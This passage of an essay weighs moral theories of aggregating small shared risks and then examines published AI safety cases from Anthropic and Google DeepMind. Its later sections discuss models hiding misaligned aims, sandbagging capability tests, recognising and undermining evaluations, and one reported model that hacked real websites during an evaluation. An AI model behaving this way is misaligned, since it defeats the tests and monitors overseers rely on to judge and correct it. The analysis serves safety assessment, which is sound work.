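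In Frick's case, a child with a paralysed leg can therefore object to the first vaccine because of the paralysis and because it was certain to happen. A child who dies can object to the second vaccine because of the death and because of the one in 1,000 risk of it. If objections to risk are strong enough, the first child has the stronger case overall, and we should make the second vaccine, as the ex ante rule says.

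Objections to risks must be given a very large weight. Suppose an objection to a paralysed leg has a strength of 20, an objection to death has a strength of 100, and an objection to a risk is proportional to the expected harm. The expected harms are then 20 and 0.1. The first child's total is greater only if an objection to a risk counts for slightly more than four times the expected harm. Being certain to lose the use of a leg would have to be four times as bad as losing it. Suikkanen grants that an objection to a risk may be much weaker than an objection to the death that results. His principles govern many similar situations, so the exact figures would differ, but the objections to risks would still have to make up for the difference between a death and a paralysed leg. He claims only that some versions of his view give this verdict, and he offers no independent way to set the weight.

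### Whose claim is it?

Steuwer thinks that the disagreement is about whose complaints count, and that it is a mistake to describe it as a debate between prospects and outcomes. Any rule for decisions under uncertainty has to work before anyone knows the outcome, so no useful rule can be about outcomes alone.

He illustrates this with two cases adapted from Otsuka. In both, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, one known man, Bob Johnson, will lose a leg. In California, exactly one of 40 million people will die. In the first case, the victim will be the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who that is. In the second case, a roulette wheel will pick the victim by pure chance.

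| Whose complaints count | Genes determine the victim | Chance determines the victim |
|---|---|---|
| People we can identify (Frick) | California | California |
| People whose fate is already settled (Steuwer) | Florida | California |
| Whoever turns out to be the victim (ex post rule) | Florida | Florida |

Steuwer argues that it matters whether we could justify the decision to each person, not whether we know their name. A president who addressed "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" would be speaking to one particular person, but no such person exists before the wheel spins. Steuwer therefore calls his view an objective ex ante view.

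He supports it with the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor does not know who has which. If she thinks of them by name, both have the same prospects, and their interests seem to agree. If she thinks of them as "the patient with X" and "the patient with Y", she can see that the treatment may help one at the expense of the other. Mahtani (2017) argues more generally in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Without a rule about which descriptions to use, "in everyone's interest beforehand" has no definite meaning.

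Steuwer's proposal supplies such a rule, but it makes decisions depend on facts that a decision-maker may not have. In Francis's lottery, the outcome is not yet determined, so the rule favours Ted. If the organisers had drawn the 800 names the day before and sealed them in an envelope, it would favour the 800. The rule would also permit the vaccine against the milder disease if the deaths were purely random, but not if they were due to an allergy that some children already had and no test could detect. A parent would have no reason to think the vaccine more dangerous in one case than in the other.

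## What is owed to many people who face one small, shared risk?

Each of the million people endangered by the invented system has about a 0.079% chance of dying in the accident, and they will either all die or all survive. If their risks were independent, each person would still have the same chance of dying, but several hundred people would almost certainly die. An ex ante rule treats these two situations alike because it considers only individual prospects, while an ex post rule can treat them differently because it considers the possible outcomes.

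### Separate risks and shared risks

If a million people each faced an independent 0.079% risk of death, almost certainly between 700 and 900 of them would die. If they all shared a single risk of that size, the expected number of deaths would still be 791, but either all of them would die or none would.

Many real dangers lie between these extremes. For example, a different system might give a million people medical advice, with each person's chance of receiving fatal advice being 1 in 100,000 if the safety argument holds and 1 in 100 if it fails. One person's bad advice does not affect anyone else, but everyone's risk depends on the same argument.

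| How the risks are related | Possible outcomes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 791 deaths, almost certainly | 791 |
| Independent once we know whether the argument holds | About 10 deaths (92.2%) or about 10,000 (7.8%) | 791 |
| Fully shared | No deaths (99.92%) or one million (0.079%) | 791 |

A false safety claim therefore tends to create shared risk even when the harms themselves are separate.

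Steuwer shows how much the pattern of possible deaths matters to ex post rules by extending the choice between Bob Johnson's leg and a hazard over California. In each of three versions, every one of 40 million Californians has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. In the first, a roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one of them. In the second, 40 million guns pose independent risks, with a 63% chance of killing at least one person and a 26% chance of killing at least two. In the third, a gas drifts over the state, with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone and otherwise no effect.

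Under an ex post rule, the wheel's victim has a full-strength claim, because somebody will certainly die. The gas produces only tiny claims. Listing the Californians by name or by how badly they would fare makes no difference, since they all share the same fate. The invented accident has the same structure as the gas.

### A hundred certain deaths or a small chance of eight million

Francis tests the standard rules with a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. One hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them, and eight million New Yorkers face a one in 10,000 chance that they will all die. We know everyone's name. We can either save the Texans, which prevents 100 expected deaths, or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which prevents 800.

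The standard rules still favour the Texans. Suppose, as before, that a claim against certain death has a strength of 100, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Under the ex ante rule, each New Yorker's claim has a strength of 0.01. Together these claims would total 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, but each is too weak to be relevant, so none counts.

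The usual ex post rules give the same answer, because there is only a one in 10,000 chance that anyone in New York will die. These rules would favour the New Yorkers if a lottery were certain to kill 800 of them, even though each person's risk would be the same.

### Why Curran finds the claims so weak

Curran reaches a similar verdict about a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million. If the citizens' risks were independent, about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. The philanthropist could then tell the patients that he was letting them die to save about 50 other people.

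Curran cannot say this about a shared risk, because in no possible outcome do 50 citizens die. He instead gives each of the 100 million citizens a complaint against death, and discounts it by the probability that the research will make no difference to whether they die. The research lowers the risk by five in ten million, so each complaint loses 99.99995% of its strength. On the scale above, each citizen's complaint is then worth 0.00005, while each patient's is worth almost 100.

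Curran does not think adding up the citizens' complaints can help. The philanthropist can be almost certain that choosing the patients would lead to no deaths, so letting them die for such weak complaints seems disrespectful. She also applies Voorhoeve's test of relevance, which is based on what people may refuse to sacrifice to save someone else. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Most people would agree that he must cross, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. Claims against such small risks are therefore irrelevant when others have claims against near-certain death.

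This test gives a less clear result for the invented system. A 0.079% risk of death is about a hundred times the estimated risk of serious injury from crossing a British road once without looking. It is debatable whether someone must accept that much danger to save a stranger. If all four safety claims are true, the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the duty to help is much more plausible.

The cases also differ because Curran's philanthropist chooses whom to help, whereas the developer's own system would cause the accident. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, the case for pausing is stronger.

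### The volcano problem

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can either fund an engineering project that makes the city safe or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. The project would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, but ex ante and ex post contractualism both favour treating Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and that her reasoning may count against these theories.

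One reply is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project. A government that protects enough cities can reasonably expect to save lives somewhere, even if any given project will probably save nobody. But if each project removed an independent 0.05% risk of disaster, the programme would need about 4,600 projects to have a 90% chance of preventing at least one. Curran notes two more problems. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worthwhile, yet each claim in its favour is still weaker than a claim against certain death. A useless project could also gain approval if it were added to a programme that is already justified.

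Her second reply is that the two probabilities are low for different reasons. Evacuation plans work, and they will probably save nobody this year only because the volcano probably won't erupt. Over a longer period, they are more likely to save lives. Efforts to shape the very distant future are unlikely to succeed because we have little control over it, however long we wait.

The hypothetical pause is more like the evacuation plan, since pausing certainly prevents the accident. But a longer period helps less than it does with the volcano, because the list of hazards is already either complete or incomplete, and a sound argument does not become unsound merely because time passes. If nothing else changed, running the system for 100 years would raise the chance of an accident only to about 5%, because the argument is probably sound.

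### In what order should an ex post rule work?

An obvious objection to Curran is that she discounts the citizens' complaints before deciding whether they are relevant. If she tested relevance first, their complaints against death would count alongside the patients', and her view would favor the research. Steuwer considers two simpler kinds of ex post rule, then shows that every order of these steps has drawbacks.

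The first simple rule uses the claims people turn out to have. Under this rule, the developer should pause if the accident is going to happen and run the system if it isn't, but the developer can't know beforehand which is true. The second rule gives a claim to whoever would be worst off in each outcome and discounts it by the chance that nobody will suffer the harm. This works for the roulette wheel, but with a shared risk the worst-off person's claim is tiny, and it stays the same whether the accident would kill one person or a million.

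A third kind of rule considers the claims everyone would have in each possible outcome, so it can take all million victims into account. It can proceed in three ways:

- **Test relevance within each outcome, then discount.** This is the rule that abandons the miner Anne to cure sore throats, because the sore throats count in the unlikely outcome where she is already dead.
- **Test relevance across all outcomes, then discount.** Suppose there is only a minute chance that Anne is still alive, and the money could instead relieve a large group of people from moderate chronic pain. Her claim against death makes theirs irrelevant, so we must attempt the rescue however hopeless it is. Curran gives a similar example, in which no amount of convenience to passengers could justify a flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because a plane might fall on him.
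- **Discount, then test relevance.** A ship with 10,000 people aboard is sinking, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is still alive. Each person's claim shrinks to one in 20,000 of its full strength, so small benefits to a large enough group can outweigh the rescue. If we knew who the possible survivor was, we would have to attempt it.

One could save the third order by treating "someone on the ship is alive" as a single outcome, whoever it is. Steuwer replies that this assumes identities do not matter, which is what ex post theorists are trying to show. The approach also fails if each passenger faces a different injury, since those outcomes differ.

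Steuwer concludes that these failures strengthen the case for ex ante rules. But such rules do little to help with shared risks, because the ex ante rule gives the New Yorkers and the million people in the invented example equally weak claims. His own version, based on objective risk, does no better. The developer's argument is already either sound or unsound, so each person's objective risk is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, and both are too small to give anyone a relevant claim.

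### Should equal expected deaths count equally?

Many people find it natural to treat two options alike if they have the same number of expected deaths. Steuwer argues that an ex post theorist cannot both accept this principle and discount claims by their improbability, because the wheel and the gas each cause one expected death but produce very different claims. The theorist could multiply each claim by the number of people who share it, but would then have to multiply the football viewers' annoyance too, and Jones would be left in agony.

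Some philosophers reject the principle. Victor Tadros compares one certain death with an option that has a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. He prefers the second option because nobody is certain to die. Steuwer answers that the second death would be just as bad for its victim as the first.

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) uses a different pair of cases. You must either fire at a person with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box. If the box is empty, nobody is inside to object to its destruction, so you could not justify shooting at a real person to avoid destroying it.

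But you do not know whether the box is empty, and if someone is inside, they have as much at stake as the person facing the gun. Even if Zameska is right, the distinction would not be a reason to favour the 500 patients, because the million people in the invented example certainly exist, even though they may not be harmed.

### Francis's case against the ex post rule

Francis argues that the ex post rule conflicts with respect for people as separate individuals, the idea that usually motivates limits on aggregation. On this idea, the strength and relevance of a claim should not depend on how many other people have similar claims. Francis calls this the Individualist Restriction and applies it to three lotteries, each with 100 million tickets, in which whoever holds the one winning number dies. In each case we can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers.

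1. Ted holds 99 million tickets. His death is almost certain, so the broken fingers are irrelevant and we must stop the lottery.
2. Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each. Someone will almost certainly die, so an ex post rule treats this case like Ted's and again makes the broken fingers irrelevant.
3. Only Bill enters, with one ticket. We may clearly prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite a tiny risk to pedestrians. The broken fingers are therefore relevant.

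Bill faces the same risk in the third lottery as each ticket-holder does in the second. If a claim based on that risk is too weak to make the broken fingers irrelevant in one lottery, it should be too weak in the other. The ex post rule can treat the two lotteries differently only if its result depends on the number of other ticket-holders.

Otsuka replies that the victim will be a real person, but Francis asks which person has the strong claim. If Bill has it because his number will come up, he should also have it when he enters alone, in which case nobody could know beforehand whether to help him. If each of the 99 million has only a weak claim, no one is left to hold a strong one.

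This argument is persuasive if we accept the restriction, but an ex post theorist can reject the restriction. Francis admits that the main arguments depend on it and challenges those who reject it to find another explanation for why many headaches should not together outweigh a death.

### Three kinds of strength

The same restriction leads Francis to reject the standard ex ante rule. We should save 800 randomly selected New Yorkers instead of Ted, so each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death must be relevant to a claim against certain death. The restriction implies that this claim would still be relevant if that New Yorker were the only one at risk, or if the same event threatened everyone together. The New Yorkers' claims therefore count in Deaths vs Risks of Death, and we should protect them.

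This seems to make Bill's claim both strong and weak. Francis resolves the tension by distinguishing three kinds of strength that the usual view treats as one:

- **Aggregative strength** is how much a claim adds to the total if it is relevant.
- **Relevance-retaining strength** is how well a claim remains relevant against strong competitors.
- **Irrelevance-making strength** is how well a claim makes weaker competitors irrelevant.

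Francis's "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance" view bases the first and third on a person's expected loss, and the second on the worst harm the person might suffer. A New Yorker's claim therefore has an aggregative strength of 0.01 and a relevance-retaining strength of 100. It remains relevant next to a Texan's claim, and the New Yorkers' claims outweigh the Texans' by 80,000 to 10,000. But one person's tiny risk of death cannot make broken fingers irrelevant, so we may still drive to the hospital or fly over the island. The view also permits a vaccine that is in every child's interest beforehand, because no child has an overall claim against it.

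Steuwer objects to treating small risks of death as relevant. Suppose we can save one of two people, and saving the first would require an ambulance that might, very improbably, kill a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's claim counts, it breaks the tie and we are required to save the other person, which he finds implausible. This seems a minor drawback, though, because the rule would still let us call the ambulance if it could save one more life.

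### Two objections to Francis's view

Francis's view, like the standard ex ante rule, can imply that preventing enough headaches outweighs preventing one death if chance will pick the victim. Besides the comparison with air pollution, Francis argues that someone who is certain to die has a powerful complaint that nobody has when the victim is unknown, and that we may drive to a pharmacy for aspirin despite the risk to other people. The implication is still uncomfortable when the accident could kill a million people. If a headache is worth 0.01, sparing ten million people a headache would outweigh the invented accident risk by 100,000 to 79,100. Ordinary expected value gives the same answer with these figures, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has reason to doubt both views.

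The second objection, from Mahtani, is that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Francis proposes using descriptions that match each person's own assessment of the risk they face, but only for cases where everyone has the same information.

That condition will often not hold for AI systems, since developers usually know more about them than the public does. This gap in knowledge hardly matters in the invented example, because everyone shares the same fate and any reasonable list gives each person the same risk.

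### When small risks accumulate

Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that partial aggregation gives unacceptable results when choices involve risk. Dougherty (2013) makes a similar argument in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. We may expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure a headache, but if we do this often enough, somebody will probably die.

Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out Horton's argument using an enormous number of people, which we can call N.

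1. You may cure one person's headache even if this has a one in N chance of killing someone else.
2. You may not cure N headaches if this is certain to kill one random person out of N others.
3. Now you walk past N buttons. Each cures one headache and gives a different person one ticket in a lottery with N tickets, whose winner will die.

Pressing any one button seems just like the first case, so you may press it, but pressing them all has the same result as the second case, which is forbidden.

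Wu replies that partial aggregation has this problem even without risk. On a typical version of the view, one should save 40 arms rather than two lives, 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms, and one life rather than 3,200 fingers. Someone who faces these choices on three consecutive days and follows the view saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when the opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

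Wu blames the assumption that a series of permissible choices must lead to a permissible result, and gives independent reasons to doubt it. For example, a person who cannot rank coffee against tea may reasonably choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have given her the same two drinks and two more dollars.

This reply answers the charge that partial aggregation is contradictory, but it leaves open whether to judge decisions separately or together. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 systems like the invented one, each with its own 500 patients and its own million people at risk, and accidents are independent. If the regulator discounts claims and then tests relevance, it will let each system run. But the chance of at least one accident is about 55%, and of at least two about 19%. Judged as one policy, running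 them all creates a million claims with a strength of about 55 and another million with a strength of about 19. All of these are relevant, and together they outweigh the claims of the 500,000 patients, so the same rule would require the regulator to pause every system.

Francis's view favours pausing either way. On this view, enough headaches can outweigh the death of a randomly selected person, so it rejects the second case and avoids Horton's contradiction.

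### What each rule implies for the invented system

The developer must weigh 500 claims with a strength of 100 against a million people's claims against a 0.079% risk of death. With the relevance cut-off at one tenth, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | How it treats the million people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Counts 791 deaths against 500 | Pause |
| Francis's view | Counts every claim at 0.079, for a total of 79,100 against 50,000 | Pause |
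| Ex post, testing relevance before discounting | Counts every claim, with the same totals | Pause |
| Standard ex ante | Finds each claim of 0.079 irrelevant | Run |
| Ex post, discounting before testing relevance (Curran) | Finds each claim of 0.079 irrelevant | Run |

The next table shows how the verdicts change with the level of doubt about the safety argument. "Counting rules" are the three above that favour pausing, and "discounted claims" are the two that favour running.

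| Chance that the argument fails | Strength of each person's claim | Expected deaths from running | Counting rules | Discounted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10,000 | Pause | Run |
| 7.8% | 0.079 | 791 | Pause | Run |
| 5% | 0.051 | 510 | Pause | Run |
| 4% | 0.041 | 410 | Run | Run |
| Zero | 0.001 | 10 | Run | Run |

The verdict based on discounted claims never changes. Even if the developer knew that one of its safety claims was false, each person's risk would be only 1%, so each person's claim would still fall short of the strength of 10 it needs to be relevant. A deadlier accident would not change the verdict either, because a billion irrelevant claims count for no more than a million do. Discounting claims therefore works much like ignoring small probabilities, which is a serious weakness in a rule for deciding about catastrophes.

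Every rule in the table favours running the system if the doubt is below the break-even level of 4.9%. Better support for the list of hazards could bring the doubt below that level, and the developer could then run the system without settling the moral dispute.

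## How have AI developers combined safety claims?

The invented developer needs a better argument for its list of hazards before it can run its system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published arguments about real systems in enough detail for outsiders to see how the claims fit together. Neither company quantified its overall confidence, but the structure of each argument shows which doubts would weaken its conclusion most.

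### Anthropic's sum of products

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. Its most formal argument concerns misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its internal processing includes something that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased and slightly more capable model, and describes eight pathways by which such a model could cause a catastrophe. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, corrupt the training data of future models or distort decisions in a major government.

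Risk here means the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic first considers misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of the eight pathways, and divides it into three kinds:

- **Known misalignment** is misalignment that the company has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
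- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

The two unknown kinds include only "severe" misalignment, which could contribute to one of the pathways. This leaves no gap, because any milder kind could not contribute by definition. For each kind, the expected harm that remains is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards do not prevent.

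Anthropic then argues that at least one factor in each product is low.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

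Two more claims address risks that are not in the table. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the risk well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the division into kinds and factors an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but he doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. The third factor is especially easy to get wrong because it must be the share of harm that safeguards miss, which can differ from the share of incidents they miss. Suppose two kinds of incident are equally likely. One would kill 10 people, and safeguards stop it 95% of the time. The other would kill 1,000, and safeguards stop it half the time. Multiplying the average death toll (505) by the share of incidents missed (27.5%) gives 139 expected deaths per incident,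 but the correct figure is 250. Using the share of incidents makes a system look safer than it is whenever the worst incidents are also the hardest to stop, which may well happen if both severity and difficulty depend on how capable the model is.

### Most of the claims depend on the first

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The formula does not include this claim. The evidence for it is mainly that the models did badly on tests of skills such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also be good at recognising tests, which would make poor results weaker evidence than they seem.

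The arguments for the other seven claims depend on this one to different degrees.

| Claim | Dependence on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models and current tests have revealed none, which is reassuring on the same condition |
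| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly the same kinds of evidence, held with less confidence |
| 5. Harm from known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Staff generally have to detect misaligned behaviour before they can stop it |
| 6. Harm from pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The same |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Partial, because the case against some pathways relies on detection |
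| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Partial, because Anthropic argues both that hiding a capable backdoor is difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe |

The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic writes in a passage about the future that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

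Some of the argument would still hold if a model could undermine its evaluations. The point about people's motives does not depend on what a model can hide. Anthropic also argues under Claim 4 that a model would have to get many things right in succession to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. This is a separate reason to think the risk is low, although a model that could undermine its evaluations might also have hidden how capable it was.

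### When the factors share a premise

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one takes the others into account. If an assessor estimates each factor separately and all of them depend on Claim 1, the product will be too low. The figures below are invented, concern unknown pervasive misalignment, and assume 90% confidence in Claim 1.

| | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false | Average |
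|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it occurs | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Product of the two | 0.1% | 18% | 1.89% |

An assessor who multiplied the two averages would get 2.9% × 18%, or about 0.52%. The true figure, 1.89%, is more than three times as high, because safeguards tend to fail in the same case in which misalignment is likely. If the harm would also be three times as great when Claim 1 is false, multiplying three separate averages would give a result almost nine times too low. An assessor who assumed Claim 1 was true would get 0.1%, which is 19 times too low even without any difference in harm.

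Expected harms can be added across the three kinds of misalignment however the kinds are related, so any error comes from the multiplication. The remedy is to estimate every factor twice, once assuming Claim 1 is true and once assuming it is false, and to average only after multiplying. In the example, this would show that about 95% of the risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that better tests of covert capabilities would be more useful than better evidence for anything else.

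Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Claim 6 without using numbers. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists, it has gone undetected, so Anthropic has probably not mitigated it. He thinks Anthropic underestimates how wrong it would have to be about its models in that case, though he grants that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

Anthropic rates risks in words rather than numbers, so nobody can show that it multiplied separate averages. It concluded that its claims support a rating of "very low" for the accidental risks in the table, but raised the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty, which was an adjustment in the right direction. Whether one step is a large enough correction depends on how likely Claim 1 is to be false and how much worse everything would be if it were.

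### Four lines of support and a chain of four steps

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four subclaims, each worded less strongly. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and also "unlikely" given its alignment assessment, the tests it uses to look for misaligned behaviour. It considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" given the training process it used, and also given experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and found their bad behaviour conspicuous. Anthropic became less confident about the lesson of these experiments after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

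Together, the four subclaims can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail in the same situations. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment may well fail together, because a model that could hide its aims would probably appear safe in both. Evidence from deliberately training misaligned models is more independent, and so more valuable than the words "somewhat unlikely" suggest. However, Mowshowitz notes that outsiders can hardly judge the evidence about training.

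In part of Claim 5, by contrast, every step must hold. Anthropic argues that a model causing reversible harm inside the company would probably make many attempts, that many of these would be covered by monitoring, that staff would probably notice at least one, and that they would then probably stop the harm. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%, so every step can be likely without supporting the conclusion that the harm "is likely to be mitigated".

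Mowshowitz doubts the step that assumes Anthropic would notice trouble. In one of the company's evaluations, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not discover this until events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. This is direct evidence about how well the company notices trouble, so it should count for more than the general expectation that many attempts would lead to at least one discovery. However, everyday use inside the company differs from an evaluation and may be subject to other checks.

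Claim 3 could also be true mainly because of how Anthropic defines "pervasive". If a model behaved badly only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, its misalignment would count as context-dependent rather than pervasive, however often those conditions arose in practice. The more worrying cases would then fall under Claim 4, in which the company has less confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

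### Risks outside the eight pathways

Claim 7 has the same role as the invented developer's claim that its list of hazards is complete. Anthropic's case for it is essentially that the company thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these pathways. Mowshowitz regards the list as useful but insufficient. People who list eight dangers and explain how they have dealt with each have learned little about a ninth, because the listed dangers are the ones they prepared for. They would learn more if the list worked like exam questions they had not seen while designing their safeguards.

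Another part of the August document shows that a list can be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months of exchanges between the company and contractors, a source of risk that the company's previous report had not considered. Although the disclosure concerned biological weapons, not misalignment, the omission is a reason to be less confident that other lists are complete.

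Claim 8 limits the overall rating. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", a total that includes it cannot be "very low", provided the words keep the same meaning. Mowshowitz points this out because Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support "very low" overall, although it settled on "low". He is inclined to say "medium". Reading the arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected them to be stronger. That response is reasonable if Anthropic presented the best case it could find.

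### The simpler argument of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the current version of its safety policy, considered whether a model called Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage an organisation that relied on it. The main argument had four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals.
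3. The model could not have undermined that assessment.
4. The model has limited ability to reason opaquely and to carry out long tasks.

These claims have different roles, so their probabilities should not be multiplied together. The first gives a starting estimate, the second adds evidence, and the third is the side-claim that makes the evidence trustworthy. If the third is false, the second loses most of its value, but the first is unaffected. The fourth is a separate reason for reassurance, since a model with bad goals may be unable to achieve them. Anthropic then described its safeguards and went through eight pathways one at a time.

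The third and fourth claims are less separate than they look. Part of the case that the model could not undermine its assessment was that it was unreliable at complex tasks. The evidence for this came from tests of its abilities, which would be misleading if the model had sandbagged, meaning deliberately performed below its real level. Anthropic discussed this possibility, but a model able to distort the results of one set of tests might well be able to distort the results of the other. The August argument's reliance on Claim 1 was therefore already present in February, but spread over two claims. The August version makes it easier to see what would happen if Claim 1 were false.

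Both documents grew out of a pilot on Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic (2025) argued separately for each pathway and was more confident about extended plans than about one-off harmful actions. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman (2025), describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages about nine pathways. Safety researchers had expected to base such a case on one of three claims: that the model is incapable of serious harm, that it is well-intentioned, or that its developers have it under control. Bowman found this approach inadequate for today's models. Without monitoring, they can already "do a lot of quite scary things", so it would not have worked to argue only that the model was incapable of serious harm.

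### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind did try an argument from incapability, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which means knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
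2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise is relatively easy to support because it is false only if the model has both abilities. But both abilities tend to improve as models become more capable, and flaws in the tests could hide both, so evidence that the model lacks the second ability may add little to evidence that it lacks the first.

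The first premise has no such backup, so if it is doubtful, the conclusion is too, however thoroughly the developer tests the model. Most of the developer's measurements concern the second premise, even though the first may be the main source of doubt.

The April 2026 external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, focuses on this weakness. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with the developer beyond clarifying the top claim and inviting comments on a draft.

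Google DeepMind had supported the first premise by arguing that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found two historical counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because a single change passed through ordinary controls into a system that could do great damage.

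CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Google DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its premise was about a model deliberately pursuing its own aims. That would defend the premise as worded, but not the reason given for it. If ordinary oversight can miss an honest mistake that costs billions, it might also miss a saboteur who is not exceptionally stealthy.

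The other support for the premise was also weak. Google DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy. The works it cited on situational awareness showed that the ability matters for safety, but not that a basic level of it is the right minimum for severe harm. The reviewers also objected on principle to an argument of the form "the model lacks this ability or that one", because their method for structuring safety cases does not allow it. This objection seems less important than whether the two inabilities are independent, since such an argument is logically sound.

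Google DeepMind gave no estimate of its confidence, so the reviewers could not tell whether the remaining doubt was acceptable. They roughly assessed the stakes and concluded that a high standard of evidence was probably necessary, especially if "internal deployment" meant use across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise.

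The reviewers also asked how long the argument would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve abilities that the argument requires the model to lack. A developer that argues from inability therefore needs to state which observations would invalidate the argument. The reviewers could identify the weak premise only because Google DeepMind had written it down, and despite their criticisms they called the case unusually explicit compared with most that developers publish. They also praised the company for releasing its tests.

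### METR's reviews

Most outside scrutiny of Anthropic's arguments has come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a separate document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR had access to an unredacted version of the report, and used public material, non-public evidence from Anthropic, and its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

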